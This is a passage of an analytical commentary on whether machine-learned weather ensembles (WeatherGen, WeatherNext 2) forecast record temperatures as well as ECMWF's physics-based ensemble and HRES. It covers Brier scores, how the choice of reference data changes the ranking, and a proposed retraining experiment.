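When the outcome is 4, the average forecast is therefore 1.44, which is 2.56 too low. When the outcome is 5, the average forecast is 3.2 too low. Rescaling the forecasts to full variance would reduce these shortfalls to 1.6 and 2 without adding any information. So a sharper forecast can look better on record days merely because it varies more.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared learned and physics-based models on record heat, cold and wind around the world. According to Wessel and colleagues, the study found that the learned models underestimated the number and intensity of records, especially for heat. Wessel and colleagues object that the study mainly compares HRES with deterministic learned models, which are trained to predict the mean.

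To avoid this mismatch, Wessel and colleagues compared ensemble forecasts of temperature over land in 2022 from ECMWF's physics-based model and two learned models, WeatherGen (which uses the GenCast design) and WeatherNext 2 (FGN). They also corrected ECMWF's ensemble statistically, as weather services often do. A record was any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum in ERA5 for the same place, month and time of day.

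| Ensemble | Records above every member | Improvement in Brier score for records | Actual records per forecast record |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 39–45% | – | 1.48 |
| ECMWF, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |

The first column covers lead times from 12 hours to five days, and the others are for three days ahead. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Both learned ensembles forecast slightly too many records rather than too few, which is hard to reconcile with Garg and colleagues' claim about all data-driven models.

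HRES was above ECMWF's ensemble mean on more than 80% of record occasions. Wessel and colleagues explain this by noting that a single physical simulation is not pulled towards the mean, but this explanation is incomplete. If HRES were a random draw from the same distribution as the ensemble, it would be above the ensemble mean about half the time, even on record days. HRES had a finer grid than the ensemble in 2022, and the study took its records from HRES's own starting states, which contain many extra records in mountains and along coasts. HRES may therefore have had a real advantage there.

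The choice of reference data also affects how the ensembles compare. The HRES starting states contained 795,818 record cases and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the reference, ECMWF's ensemble had a better Brier score for records than both learned ensembles at 72 hours, but a worse one at 84 hours. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations supported the original ranking. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for station records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%.

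These results suggest that scarce examples are not a major obstacle to forecasting local heat records. The learned ensembles also had few examples of such heat at each location, but they gave useful probabilities for it. But a temperature that breaks the record in London may be normal for Madrid, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite evidence that networks can learn from similar events in other regions. The results cover only temperature in a single year, so they provide little evidence about cyclones or extreme rain.

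A clearer test, which Wessel and colleagues recommend, would be to remove the most extreme events from the training data and retrain the model. Researchers could measure the effects of averaging and scarce examples separately by doing this with both a squared-error loss and a probabilistic one, using the same network.
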